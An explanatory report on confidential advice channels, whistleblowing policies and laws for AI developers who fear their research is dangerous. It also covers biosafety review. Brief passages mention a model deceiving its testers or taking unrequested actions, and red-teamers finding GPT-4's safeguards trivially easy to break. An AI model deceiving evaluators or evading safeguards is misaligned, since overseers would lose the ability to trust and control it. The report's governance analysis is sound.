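# Confidential Advice for Developers Who Fear Their Own AI Research Is Dangerous

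## Why would a researcher need confidential advice about their own result?

Some AI research produces results that could help people do harm. A developer may discover that a model can help plan an attack, or find a training method that would make every laboratory's models stronger. The developer must then decide whether to continue, publish, tell an authority or say nothing. This usually requires knowledge the developer lacks, such as how hard a weapon would be to build or how many other people already have the same result. Confidential advice can provide that knowledge before the developer commits to anything. Biologists, cryptographers and software security researchers faced versions of this problem long before AI developers did, and built institutions to deal with it.

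Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that uses AI to look for drugs against rare diseases, ran into this problem after the Swiss conference series Spiez Convergence asked it to speak about how someone could misuse its technology. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) describes the series as an exchange between science, arms control and international security. The team later wrote of potential misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us," in a passage that appears in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally marks down any that look poisonous. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, reversed the scoring to favor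 toxicity and left the program running overnight. It proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The molecules, which nobody made, included known chemical weapons and many new structures that the software rated as more toxic than the nerve agent VX.

Ekins told Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that he did not sleep that night. He and Urbina thought about deleting the file but decided against it because anyone with basic coding skills and public data could repeat the exercise, and perhaps someone already had. Going public was also risky. "We could inspire instead of prevent," Urbina said. They stopped the work, presented it at the conference without the specifics, and published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. White House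 officials then asked for the list of molecules. Ekins refused them, as well as the scientists who had asked for it.

Urbina told Chemistry World that the team had looked for guidelines on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and found none. According to Radiolab, the two men decided between themselves what to do. Security specialists did become involved. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London co-authored the commentary, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory signed a follow-up letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). But a team that had found the same result by accident, without an invitation to an arms control conference, would have had no obvious way to meet such people.

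The commentary called for a hotline because the team saw few checks on companies that synthesise chemicals to order and thought a single bad actor could do real damage. According to King's College London's summary, people would use the hotline to alert the authorities to a lapse, or to someone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. That would help a person who had seen someone else's misconduct, but it would have done little for Ekins on his sleepless night, when nobody had done anything wrong and he was alarmed only by his own result.

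### What a consultation channel is

A consultation channel is a person or body that gives a researcher expert advice in confidence, before any decision to report or publish. People easily confuse it with other arrangements for dealing with dangerous research, but these differ from it in who starts the process, how much people know by then, and who decides afterwards.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | What people know by then | Who decides afterwards |
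|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation channel | The researcher, by choice | Perhaps only that something looks worrying | The researcher |
| Whistleblowing | An insider, often against the employer's wishes | The insider suspects wrongdoing or danger | Whoever can act on the disclosure, such as a regulator |
| Incident reporting | Whoever runs the system or saw it fail | Something has gone wrong | The body that receives the report |
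| Publication review | An author, journal or employer, once there is a manuscript | The result, usually in full | The editor or reviewing body |
| Licensing | An applicant who needs permission | The activity that the applicant plans | The licensing authority |

The last column matters most. If the adviser can forbid publication, or must pass every enquiry to an authority, then the researcher is applying for a licence or filing a report, and someone who is merely unsure has good reason to stay away. A consultation may well lead to one of the other arrangements, since the adviser can recommend reporting the result that day, but the researcher decides whether to follow the advice.

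Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Chemistry World about a similar arrangement. Machine Intelligence Garage, a British programme for AI start-ups that Avin advised, put every company through an ethics consultation in its first weeks and asked how someone might misuse its technology. That probably catches some problems early, but the programme starts the conversation, before the company has a result to worry about.

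### What makes asking hard

Researchers who fear their result is dangerous may be wrong, and it is hard for them to tell. Urbina himself expected false positives among the predictions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons of mass destruction at George Mason University, told Radiolab that she found the paper "a little bit too alarmist". She compared the output to a list of ingredients for a cake, and said that scientists who tried to make known chemicals more harmful have very often failed, even with small changes. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee, doubted in Chemistry World that more toxic weapons would make any qualitative difference, since the existing ones are toxic enough. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University, by contrast, told Scientific American that the speed of the search could still hasten the making of weapons. A later review, *Drugging the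 Undruggable in Oncology*, gives the most careful reading: the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design tool, but not whether the particular structures are toxic, because nobody tested them.

That argument took place after publication. A conversation with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley beforehand might have changed the paper's tone, or at least left Ekins less worried that night. She could also have been wrong, which is a reason to want more than one adviser.

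Asking for advice can also spread the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of risk its usual name, "information hazard", which he defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea if a capable person can fill in the details. Drawing attention to something already public can also add to the risk, because it shows an adversary where to look. On these definitions, the list of 40,000 molecules is a data hazard, reversing the software's preference is an idea hazard, and the press coverage created an attention hazard. Withholding the list addressed only the data hazard. Ekins seems to have recognized this, since he told Radiolab that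 it was bad enough to have told people how to do it.

A researcher who seeks advice is in the same position on a smaller scale. They can usually withhold the data in a first conversation, but often they cannot ask the question without revealing the idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes an example from physics. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to the paper, set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

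Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. If developers consulted an adviser only in emergencies, anyone who noticed the call could infer that they had found something serious. Routine consultations, including about questions that turn out to be trivial, would make the serious ones harder to identify.

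An employer can also limit whom a researcher may consult. Ekins ran his company, so when the White House asked for the data he could answer on the spot. An engineer at a large AI developer rarely has that freedom. Bostrom lists non-disclosure agreements among the ways firms protect what they know, and such an agreement can make it a breach of contract to describe an unpublished result to an outside expert. The engineer can then talk freely only to colleagues, who have a stake in the project. A manager may have a release date to meet, and a co-author may want the paper published. Even honest colleagues can find it easier than an outsider would to believe that the result is harmless. Raising a false alarm in front of them is also embarrassing, which gives the engineer another reason to wait.

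### When any one person can publish

Relying on their own judgement, without advice, might be tolerable if only one researcher ever had the result. Usually several do, and Bostrom and colleagues showed that when many people can each act alone, the one who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

Take a result that really is harmful, in the hands of five researchers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%. So if any one of them may publish, the chance of publication is 41%. If a majority must agree, at least three have to make the same mistake, and the chance falls to 0.9%:

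10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Bostrom and colleagues assume, in this example and throughout, that everyone is trying to serve the common good. In their general model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful, and each person sees V plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, the chance that at least one of N people wrongly goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N. If the errors are normally distributed and V is one standard deviation below zero, that chance reaches about one half with only four people.

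These figures assume that the researchers make errors independently, but in a real laboratory they often will not. Five engineers on one project may rely on the same faulty test or share the same mistaken belief about how hard a weapon is to build. The table keeps each person's error rate at 10% and changes only how often all five share a single judgment.

| How often the five share one judgement | Any one may publish | A majority must agree |
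|---|---|---|
| Never (independent errors) | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half the time | 25% | 5% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

If five engineers on a team all make the same errors, a vote among them is no more reliable than one engineer's opinion. This is the best argument for bringing in an adviser from outside the team. The adviser can be useful without being cleverer than the engineers, as long as he or she makes different mistakes.

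Bostrom and colleagues consider several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. Everyone concerned could share their data and reasoning, but when the information is itself hazardous, sharing it may be the act in dispute. Without communicating, each person could also set a higher bar for acting, because whoever goes ahead is probably the most optimistic of the group. In an example where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of one, the best bar is an estimated value of 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, whereas a naive person would act on any estimate above zero. But a lone researcher has to guess how many others hold the same result, and an adviser who hears from several laboratories would be better placed to make that guess.

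"The Unilateralist's Curse" also proposes deferring to a group or an institution. But if each adviser can block publication alone, the curse is reversed, and one person's mistake is enough to suppress a useful result. If five reviewers each have a veto and an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless, useful result to be dangerous, at least one of them will block it 41% of the time.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the curse is not a problem worth curing, and remarks that people tend to bring up the idea when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues raise the hardest case themselves. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and he would presumably have kept quiet if he had first imagined a vote among the people with access to them. They reply that people may remember successful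 unilateral acts better than failed ones, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders. They also concede that past societies may have been so deferential that some rashness did them good. This is a serious objection to any rule that makes researchers obey the majority, but a much weaker objection to advice, since a researcher who has heard the case against publishing can still publish.

### Kinds of worrying result

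The expert a developer needs depends on what the developer has found. The MegaSyn result was a dangerous skill in a model, and general-purpose chatbots have since raised similar concerns. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared chatbot conversations about biological weapons with a reporter but considered some of the material too dangerous to share. Futurism reports that David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford University whom an AI company had hired to test its chatbot, would not name the company or the pathogen for fear of inspiring someone. Both men could judge what they were reading, but most of the engineers who train such models are not specialists and need a biologist or a chemist. They may also need help deciding what to do next, because useful and harmful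 skills can be hard to separate. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of models that can design antibodies for treatment but can also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

Other findings concern weaknesses in outside systems, such as the flaws in cryptography that AI developers reported in 2026. The system's owner may be able to fix the weakness, so the developer mostly needs to know whom to tell, in what order and how much. A developer may also find unexpected behaviour in a model, such as deceiving its testers or taking actions nobody asked for, and first needs to establish whether the behaviour is real or a quirk of the test. That requires someone who knows how such tests go wrong, and often access to the model, which only the employer can grant.

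The remaining kind of result is a method that makes models more capable. The following sections use "capability findings" to mean both these methods and results showing that an AI system can do something new. A training method is close to a pure idea hazard, since a sentence or two may be enough for a competent rival to use it. It is also likely to be the employer's most valuable secret, so the non-disclosure agreement is most restrictive here. No vendor can issue a patch for it. Any harm depends on what other people build with the stronger models, which neither a chemist nor a security engineer is especially qualified to predict.

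## Where can an AI developer take such a fear today?

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop making staff sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the employer, and to let employees raise concerns with board members, regulators and watchdog groups. They also asked companies to promise not to retaliate against anyone who went public after trying those channels and failing.

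The letter followed a dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork. Departing staff had to sign such an agreement or lose shares they had already earned. TIME reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of the company's governance team, refused to sign and believed he was giving up millions of dollars. OpenAI withdrew the threat after the news site Vox wrote about it. But Kokotajlo and William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TIME that broad confidentiality agreements still made it risky to speak publicly. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, criticized the letter because he thought safety work there depended on staff trusting each other to keep confidences.

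A right to warn mostly helps people who have already concluded there is something to warn about. Saunders, who discussed the letter with the law professor Lawrence Lessig on Big Technology Podcast's *What the Ex-OpenAI Safety Employees Are Worried About* (2024), also wanted people to be able to get a neutral expert's opinion before taking any formal step. In September 2024 Kevin Frazier, another law professor, proposed in MIT Technology Review that volunteers run an AI safety hotline. Unlike the hotline the MegaSyn team wanted, Frazier's would have been open to AI workers who were still unsure about what they had seen.

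There seems to be a need for confidential advice. Karl Koch, who founded a nonprofit for AI whistleblowers, asked a senior safety team member at a leading AI company how much difficulty in judging risks kept people from speaking up. The team member called it an extremely high barrier. Koch recounts this in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and adds that junior staff often rated the barrier lower. He suggests that they may work on more concrete problems, but warns that his sample is small.

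### Third Opinion

Koch's organization, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, formerly OAISIS), is based in Berlin. In late 2024 it launched Third Opinion, the existing service closest to a consultation channel, and was still offering it in 2026. Koch says one of the OpenAI whistleblowers helped develop the service.

AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains the procedure through an invented employee named Tom. He works at Omega AI Labs, which does not publish the results of its model evaluations, and he cannot tell whether he is overreacting. He uses his own computer and Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, to ask whether his lab should publish the results. AIWI does not ask for his name or store an email address, so it cannot notify him of a reply and he has to keep logging in to check.

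AIWI's staff then work on the question with Tom, in an anonymous call if he likes. They remove anything that could identify him or his employer and try to make the question specific enough for an expert to answer. AIWI tells users to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could guess who sent it. It also suggests that they disguise their writing style with a language model on a private machine. Tom ends up asking what a lab should weigh when it decides whether to publish evaluations, when it should keep them private, and what the leading labs have done publicly.

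Tom and AIWI choose the experts together. Tom knows of two suitable researchers and AIWI knows of a third. The experts must be independent of Tom's employer, and they see the question only after accepting confidentiality terms. Tom learns their names only if he asks and they agree, but he can refuse to show his question to anyone he cannot identify. AIWI gathers the answers over three weeks, passes them on to Tom and relays any follow-up questions. Tom uses what he learns to argue for a different policy at work. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity and does not act on a question without the user's consent.

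Tom's question keeps most of its meaning when AIWI makes it general, because it concerns a policy that any lab might have. The same is true of some questions about dangerous results. Sean Ekins, for instance, could have asked how hard it is to turn a predicted toxic molecule into a usable weapon, and a weapons specialist could have answered without knowing anything about his company or software.

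An engineer who has found a better training method would get much less from the service. An expert would need to know roughly how the method works to estimate how much it would strengthen other companies' models, and the rule against sharing confidential information prevents the engineer from explaining that. The engineer could ask how large an improvement ought to worry a laboratory, but would still have to decide alone whether the result crosses that threshold.

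It is also unclear how well such an engineer fits the service's remit. AIWI asks users to confirm that their concern involves their organization possibly acting against the public interest. A researcher who is worried only by an experiment, and whose employer has done nothing wrong, could not honestly confirm this. But AIWI's examples of suitable topics include capability jumps, unintended model capabilities and dual-use concerns, and it encourages people who are unsure to submit their question anyway, so it would probably accept many of these cases.

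A more serious problem is that AIWI's terms allow a hazardous idea to spread. Experts may use the questions in their own research and publications, as long as nobody can trace them back to the service. AIWI argues that no other promise would be realistic, since anyone qualified to answer is probably working on the subject already. That seems fair for a question about severance contracts or publication policy, but if the question contains an idea hazard, the terms keep the asker's identity secret and not the idea.

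AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert, that the expert will be right, or that the user will stay anonymous. At launch, it warned that a court could force it to hand over any conversations it had not yet deleted. Deleting old conversations reduces that risk. The restriction on sharing confidential details weakens the technical advice, but it also protects the user if the service's security or legal defences fail.

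AIWI does not appear to have published any figures on how many people have used Third Opinion, and Koch gave none in the interview. He estimated that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the most serious problems, and thought there might be dozens of highly critical cases. With so few potential users, low use would not necessarily mean the service had failed. But without figures or case histories, nobody outside AIWI can tell whether the advice has been good.

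### Asking inside the company

A developer can usually discuss details with colleagues that an outside expert may not see. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", which covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm, such as emerging risks from new model capabilities. An employee can therefore report a fear about their own research without accusing anyone of misconduct.

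OpenAI prefers employees to raise such concerns in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. Employees who are uncomfortable doing so or unsure how to can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which allows anonymous two-way communication. Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. They may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, or send it to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board.

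This could work as a consultation, but the employee may not learn much from it. The review is meant to ensure that OpenAI's decision-makers have enough information. OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review ends, but does not promise to share the experts' reasoning. Its more specific deadlines, an acknowledgment within two business days and an update within 30 days, appear in the procedure for misconduct.

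AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable models. It says OpenAI wholly or partly adopted eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. But AIWI could not tell whether the subject-matter experts come from inside or outside the company, and found no way to appeal an outcome. AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before escalating any high-stakes concern, even internally.

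The policy is much less helpful to someone who wants an outside opinion. OpenAI allows employees to report to regulators, law enforcement and legislators without telling the company first, but it also lists unauthorized disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. An employee would therefore be safer taking a concern about an unpublished result to Congress than describing that result to a university biologist.

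Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, as AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), issued as version 3.4 in July 2026, sets out how the company will assess and manage the risks of its models. An employee can use the reporting policy if the company skips a safety step that it promised to take. A researcher who has followed every rule and is frightened by the result has no breach to report, and would have to rely on colleagues and managers.

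Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Its staff come under Google's general code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation. Google gave the institute further details in a survey, including how it investigates reports and protects confidentiality. AIWI found in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had still not published policies. While campaigning for companies to publish their policies, AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter from an AI company it has not named.

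Some smaller organizations tried to contain dangerous results through secrecy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced in 2018 that it would keep most new research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published rules that classified its projects as secret, private or public. Under both policies, researchers did not have to decide alone whether to publish, but the policies were of little help to anyone who wanted a second opinion from outside the organization.

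### Friends and trusted outsiders

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, faced this problem in late 2022, before Third Opinion existed. He had joined the "red team" for GPT-4, which OpenAI asked to look for dangerous or unwanted behavior in the model before its release. The team had about two dozen members and received little guidance. When OpenAI gave them a version that it expected to refuse harmful requests, they found the safeguards trivially easy to break. Labenz was worried because the model had improved enormously while OpenAI's control over it seemed not to have improved at all. He did not think GPT-4 itself would do irreversible damage.

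OpenAI's staff would not answer Labenz's questions, so he described the situation to friends who worked on AI safety. They agreed that it sounded concerning, and one suggested approaching the board, since a nonprofit then governed the company. He did, and soon afterwards OpenAI removed him from the project, saying he had talked to outsiders. Labenz thinks the conversations benefited OpenAI, because he might otherwise have gone to the press.

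A few weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Labenz saw that the company had better safeguards than it had told the red team. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that the impression OpenAI had given him was "way worse actually than the underlying reality". His friends could help him decide whom to approach, but they knew even less about OpenAI's plans than he did, so only the company could have told him that part of his concern was mistaken.

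Labenz believes he would have used Third Opinion and that it might have kept him on good terms with OpenAI. It would at least have spared him from approaching outsiders himself. But he would have had to leave out most of what he knew about an unreleased model. The red team had only about two dozen people, so even a fairly general question about a powerful model with weak safeguards could have suggested that one of them had asked it.

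An employee who removes the confidential parts of a document before sharing it can still get into trouble. OpenAI's official main reason for firing the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 was that he had leaked information in a memo he shared with outside researchers. According to his account, related by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #8*, he had redacted the confidential material first, and the only leak the company could point to was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028. Researchers who consult friends therefore have to guess what their employer will later consider secret, and the friends have no legal duty to keep quiet.

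In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a project that tracked what AI companies were doing about safety, offered to talk with their employees and to put potential whistleblowers in touch with people who could help. He described the service as experimental and committed to it for only a month. When a reader asked for evidence that he could keep conversations confidential, he admitted that he could not really provide any. Another reader vouched for him. That may be enough for people who know him or the person vouching, but it gives other engineers little reason to trust him.

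### Lawyers

A lawyer can hear confidential details, and legal privilege generally protects what a client says while seeking legal advice. AIWI refers people to organizations that help them find a lawyer, often for free, including The Signals Network, the Government Accountability Project and Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry. Some also offer psychological counseling, and none requires the person to disclose anything afterwards. Demand seems to be growing. The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI* reports that requests more than tripled in 2025, although that figure is not limited to AI companies.

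AIWI repeats a warning from the National Whistleblower Center that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest. An employee who treats a company lawyer as their own may give the employer a full account of the problem while believing that the conversation is private.

Koch found that insiders often doubt whether a lawyer would understand their technical problem. *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns* describes how AIWI tries to solve this. If someone is still worried after using Third Opinion, AIWI can introduce the experts to the person's lawyers where the law permits. The experts may then be able to examine the details under legal privilege.

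This is probably the closest an employee of a large AI company can now get to full technical advice from outside. It is slow, and AIWI designed it for people who may become whistleblowers. Someone who wants to know within days whether to run another experiment is unlikely to hire a lawyer first.

A lawyer's duty of confidentiality also does not settle whether the client was allowed to share the employer's trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes this condition. A researcher who suspects a crime can probably rely on the immunity. It is less clear whether a researcher who has only found a disturbingly effective training method can.

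### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mainly prevent employers from punishing people who make certain disclosures to certain recipients. The most important older law for AI workers is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, because most frontier developers are headquartered there. It protects employees who report violations of any law or regulation, either to the government or within the company. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of an employee who discovers that a model can be extremely effective at helping someone make a biological weapon, and whose company releases it anyway. If the release broke no law, section 1102.5 would not protect the employee for telling the government.

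California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly fills that gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks at frontier developers. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, but they do not need to identify a broken law. They may report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over them or can investigate the problem. The company cannot use a contract to forbid these disclosures.

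The danger does have to be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that an earlier draft, which had a similar list, would not cover a model that gave excellent guidance on attacks with conventional explosives. A training method that makes models generally more capable would be even harder to fit into such a list.

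SB 53 gives little protection to an engineer who is only asking whether a result is dangerous. The engineer may not yet have reasonable cause to believe that it is, and an independent scientist is not among the permitted recipients of a disclosure. The law does require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly commit to those updates, although the company may provide them in practice.

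New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, imposes safety duties on frontier developers but adds no comparable protection for their employees. Those employees have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) lists among the possible grounds for a retaliation suit. Section 740 covers an employer's activities, even legal ones, that an employee reasonably believes pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of casualties, which makes it broader than SB 53 in that respect. But it applies to disclosures to a supervisor or a public body, so it would not cover a private question to an outside expert.

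The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. AIWI's *Engagement and Advocacy* calls it the world's first whistleblowing channel specializing in AI, and describes confidentiality rules modeled on the EU's Whistleblowing Directive. AIWI advised on the tool's development. According to Koch, the directive's protection against retaliation extends to the AI Act from August 2026.

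The AI Office's tool and the directive both deal with breaches of EU law, so neither is meant for a danger that involves no breach. They may still cover more dangers than this suggests, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Koch thinks a company "flying blind" about misuse of its models would probably be in breach already. A researcher could use the tool to ask whether something counts as a breach, but the tool exists to inform the AI Office, which has no duty to reply with a technical assessment.

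The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further than current federal law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the bill would cover reports of a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a model or the methods behind it. Employees could not sign these rights away, but the bill would protect only reports made to the government or within the company. Bullock and Arnold expect it to exclude highly speculative fears, which is how many worries about a new capability begin. The bill had support from both parties, but AIWI reported in January 2026 that Congress had not enacted it.

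OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because they fear losing trade secrets, according to The Information. The Institute for Law & AI, which supports such laws, also warns that a very broad one could let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff, or protect someone who published instructions that criminals could use. Lawmakers have responded by limiting who may receive a disclosure. These limits reduce the number of people who see dangerous information, but they also exclude most of the scientists who could tell a researcher whether the information is dangerous.

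Officials may not be able to fill that role. Koch asks listeners to imagine an interpretability researcher, who studies how models work internally, trying to explain a confusing result to an attorney general. Even if the attorney general understood the result, none of these laws would require the government to give the researcher an expert opinion.

The table compares the routes for an employee whose result is still confidential.

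| Route | What the employee may disclose | To whom | Protection | Does technical advice come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Opinion | A general question without confidential details | Independent experts, through AIWI | Anonymity and confidentiality terms, but a court could order disclosure | Yes, on the general question |
| Company channels | Usually the full result, within internal access limits | Managers, compliance staff and internal committees | The company's promise not to retaliate, plus any law that applies | Possibly, but OpenAI promises only to say when its review has ended |
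| Friends and informal advisers | Only what the confidentiality agreement allows | Anyone the employee trusts | None beyond personal trust | Yes, if the friend has the right expertise |
| Independent lawyer, including through Psst | Details needed for legal advice, though trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law | The lawyer, and possibly an expert whom the lawyer brings in | Legal privilege | Only if an expert joins |
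| California's SB 53 | Evidence of a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act | The attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company | Protection from retaliation for employees with safety duties | No requirement |
| New York's section 740 | Suspected lawbreaking or a substantial and specific public danger | A supervisor or public body | Right to sue over retaliation | No requirement |
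| EU AI Office tool | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | AI Office staff | Anonymity, and protection from retaliation under the directive | No requirement |
| US federal bill | Lawbreaking, a substantial and specific danger, or a security weakness | The government or people in the company | None unless Congress passes it | No requirement |

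## How do research committees review work that may be dangerous?

An American university almost certainly has an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which reviews a biologist's plan for a risky experiment before the work begins. These committees have existed for about fifty years, and other countries have since set up committees that only advise. Both kinds give researchers early access to experts, which AI developers mostly lack.

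The committees grew out of biologists' fears about their own work. In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that a harmless laboratory bacterium could pick up a gene that made it dangerous. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based on that principle in 1976 and relied on local committees to apply them.

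The organizers of the Asilomar conference focused on accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) inherited that focus. They mainly ask whether an organism could escape or infect a worker, and have much less reason to ask how an outsider could misuse the published result.

### What a biosafety committee sees and decides

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) has at least five members, who together must know enough to judge the safety of genetic engineering. At least two must have no other connection to the institution and represent the surrounding community. The project's lead scientist, or principal investigator, sends the committee a description of the genetic material, the organism that will receive it and the proposed containment.

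Most experiments with disease-causing organisms need the committee's approval before they start. Researchers can begin some lower-risk work as soon as they notify the committee, and much routine work is exempt. A few experiments, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on to treat the infection, also need approval from NIH.

The committee can approve a plan, ask for changes or require stricter containment, and it reviews approved work from time to time. However, NIH (2026), in a comparison of its current guidelines with a proposed replacement, notes that a committee needs the agency's approval to lower a project's containment level. Institutions must also report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within thirty days, and the more serious exposures immediately.

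Almost all of this review concerns planned work. If an approved experiment produces a surprising result, the researcher has to return to the committee if the plan needs to change or someone has been exposed. A researcher who just wants to know what the result means can call the biosafety officer, who may well be helpful, but the formal procedure was not designed for such questions.

The committees have also become more public. Since June 2025 NIH has posted the names and roles of their members, according to the CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. NIH also expects institutions to post the approved minutes of every meeting held since then, though they may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Even so, public minutes give researchers a reason to keep a half-formed worry off the agenda, especially if it is about an idea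 that others could copy.

UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), written under earlier federal rules, assigns research with potential for misuse to a subset of the biosafety committee that excludes the community members. This means fewer people hear dangerous details, but it removes the only committee members who do not work for the university or in its field.

In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend coverage from genetic engineering to nearly all laboratory research with biohazards, including natural pathogens and toxins. It would apply to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH money, whoever pays for the project. The institution would have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance and renew it every four years.

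The draft would speed up some reviews by letting one committee member or a small group approve certain low-risk experiments, which now need the whole committee's approval. Institutions would report fewer minor accidents to NIH, but they would have to post all their incident reports on a public website, including the minor ones NIH no longer wants to receive, and use a standard template for committee minutes. This would help outsiders compare institutions, but it could also make staff more reluctant to report small mistakes. It is hard to know in advance which effect would be larger.

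The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and NIH was still considering the draft in late November. It would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

### The US policy of July 2026

The US government began writing separate rules for research that someone could misuse in 2012, after a controversy over experiments with H5N1 bird flu. It revised and added to them several times, most recently in 2024. On July 20, 2026, the White House science office approved a single replacement. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the federal health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), presents the replacement as a clearer standard than the earlier "complex and subjective" policies.

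The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy defines this as work with a biological agent that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", which can include an information hazard. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens and experiments. The new definition can apply to any biological agent, so researchers can no longer confirm that their work is exempt by checking a list.

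The second category is "potential" dangerous research, which the government may still fund after a review. "Potential" means that scientists in the field would expect a listed outcome with more than a trivial likelihood. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

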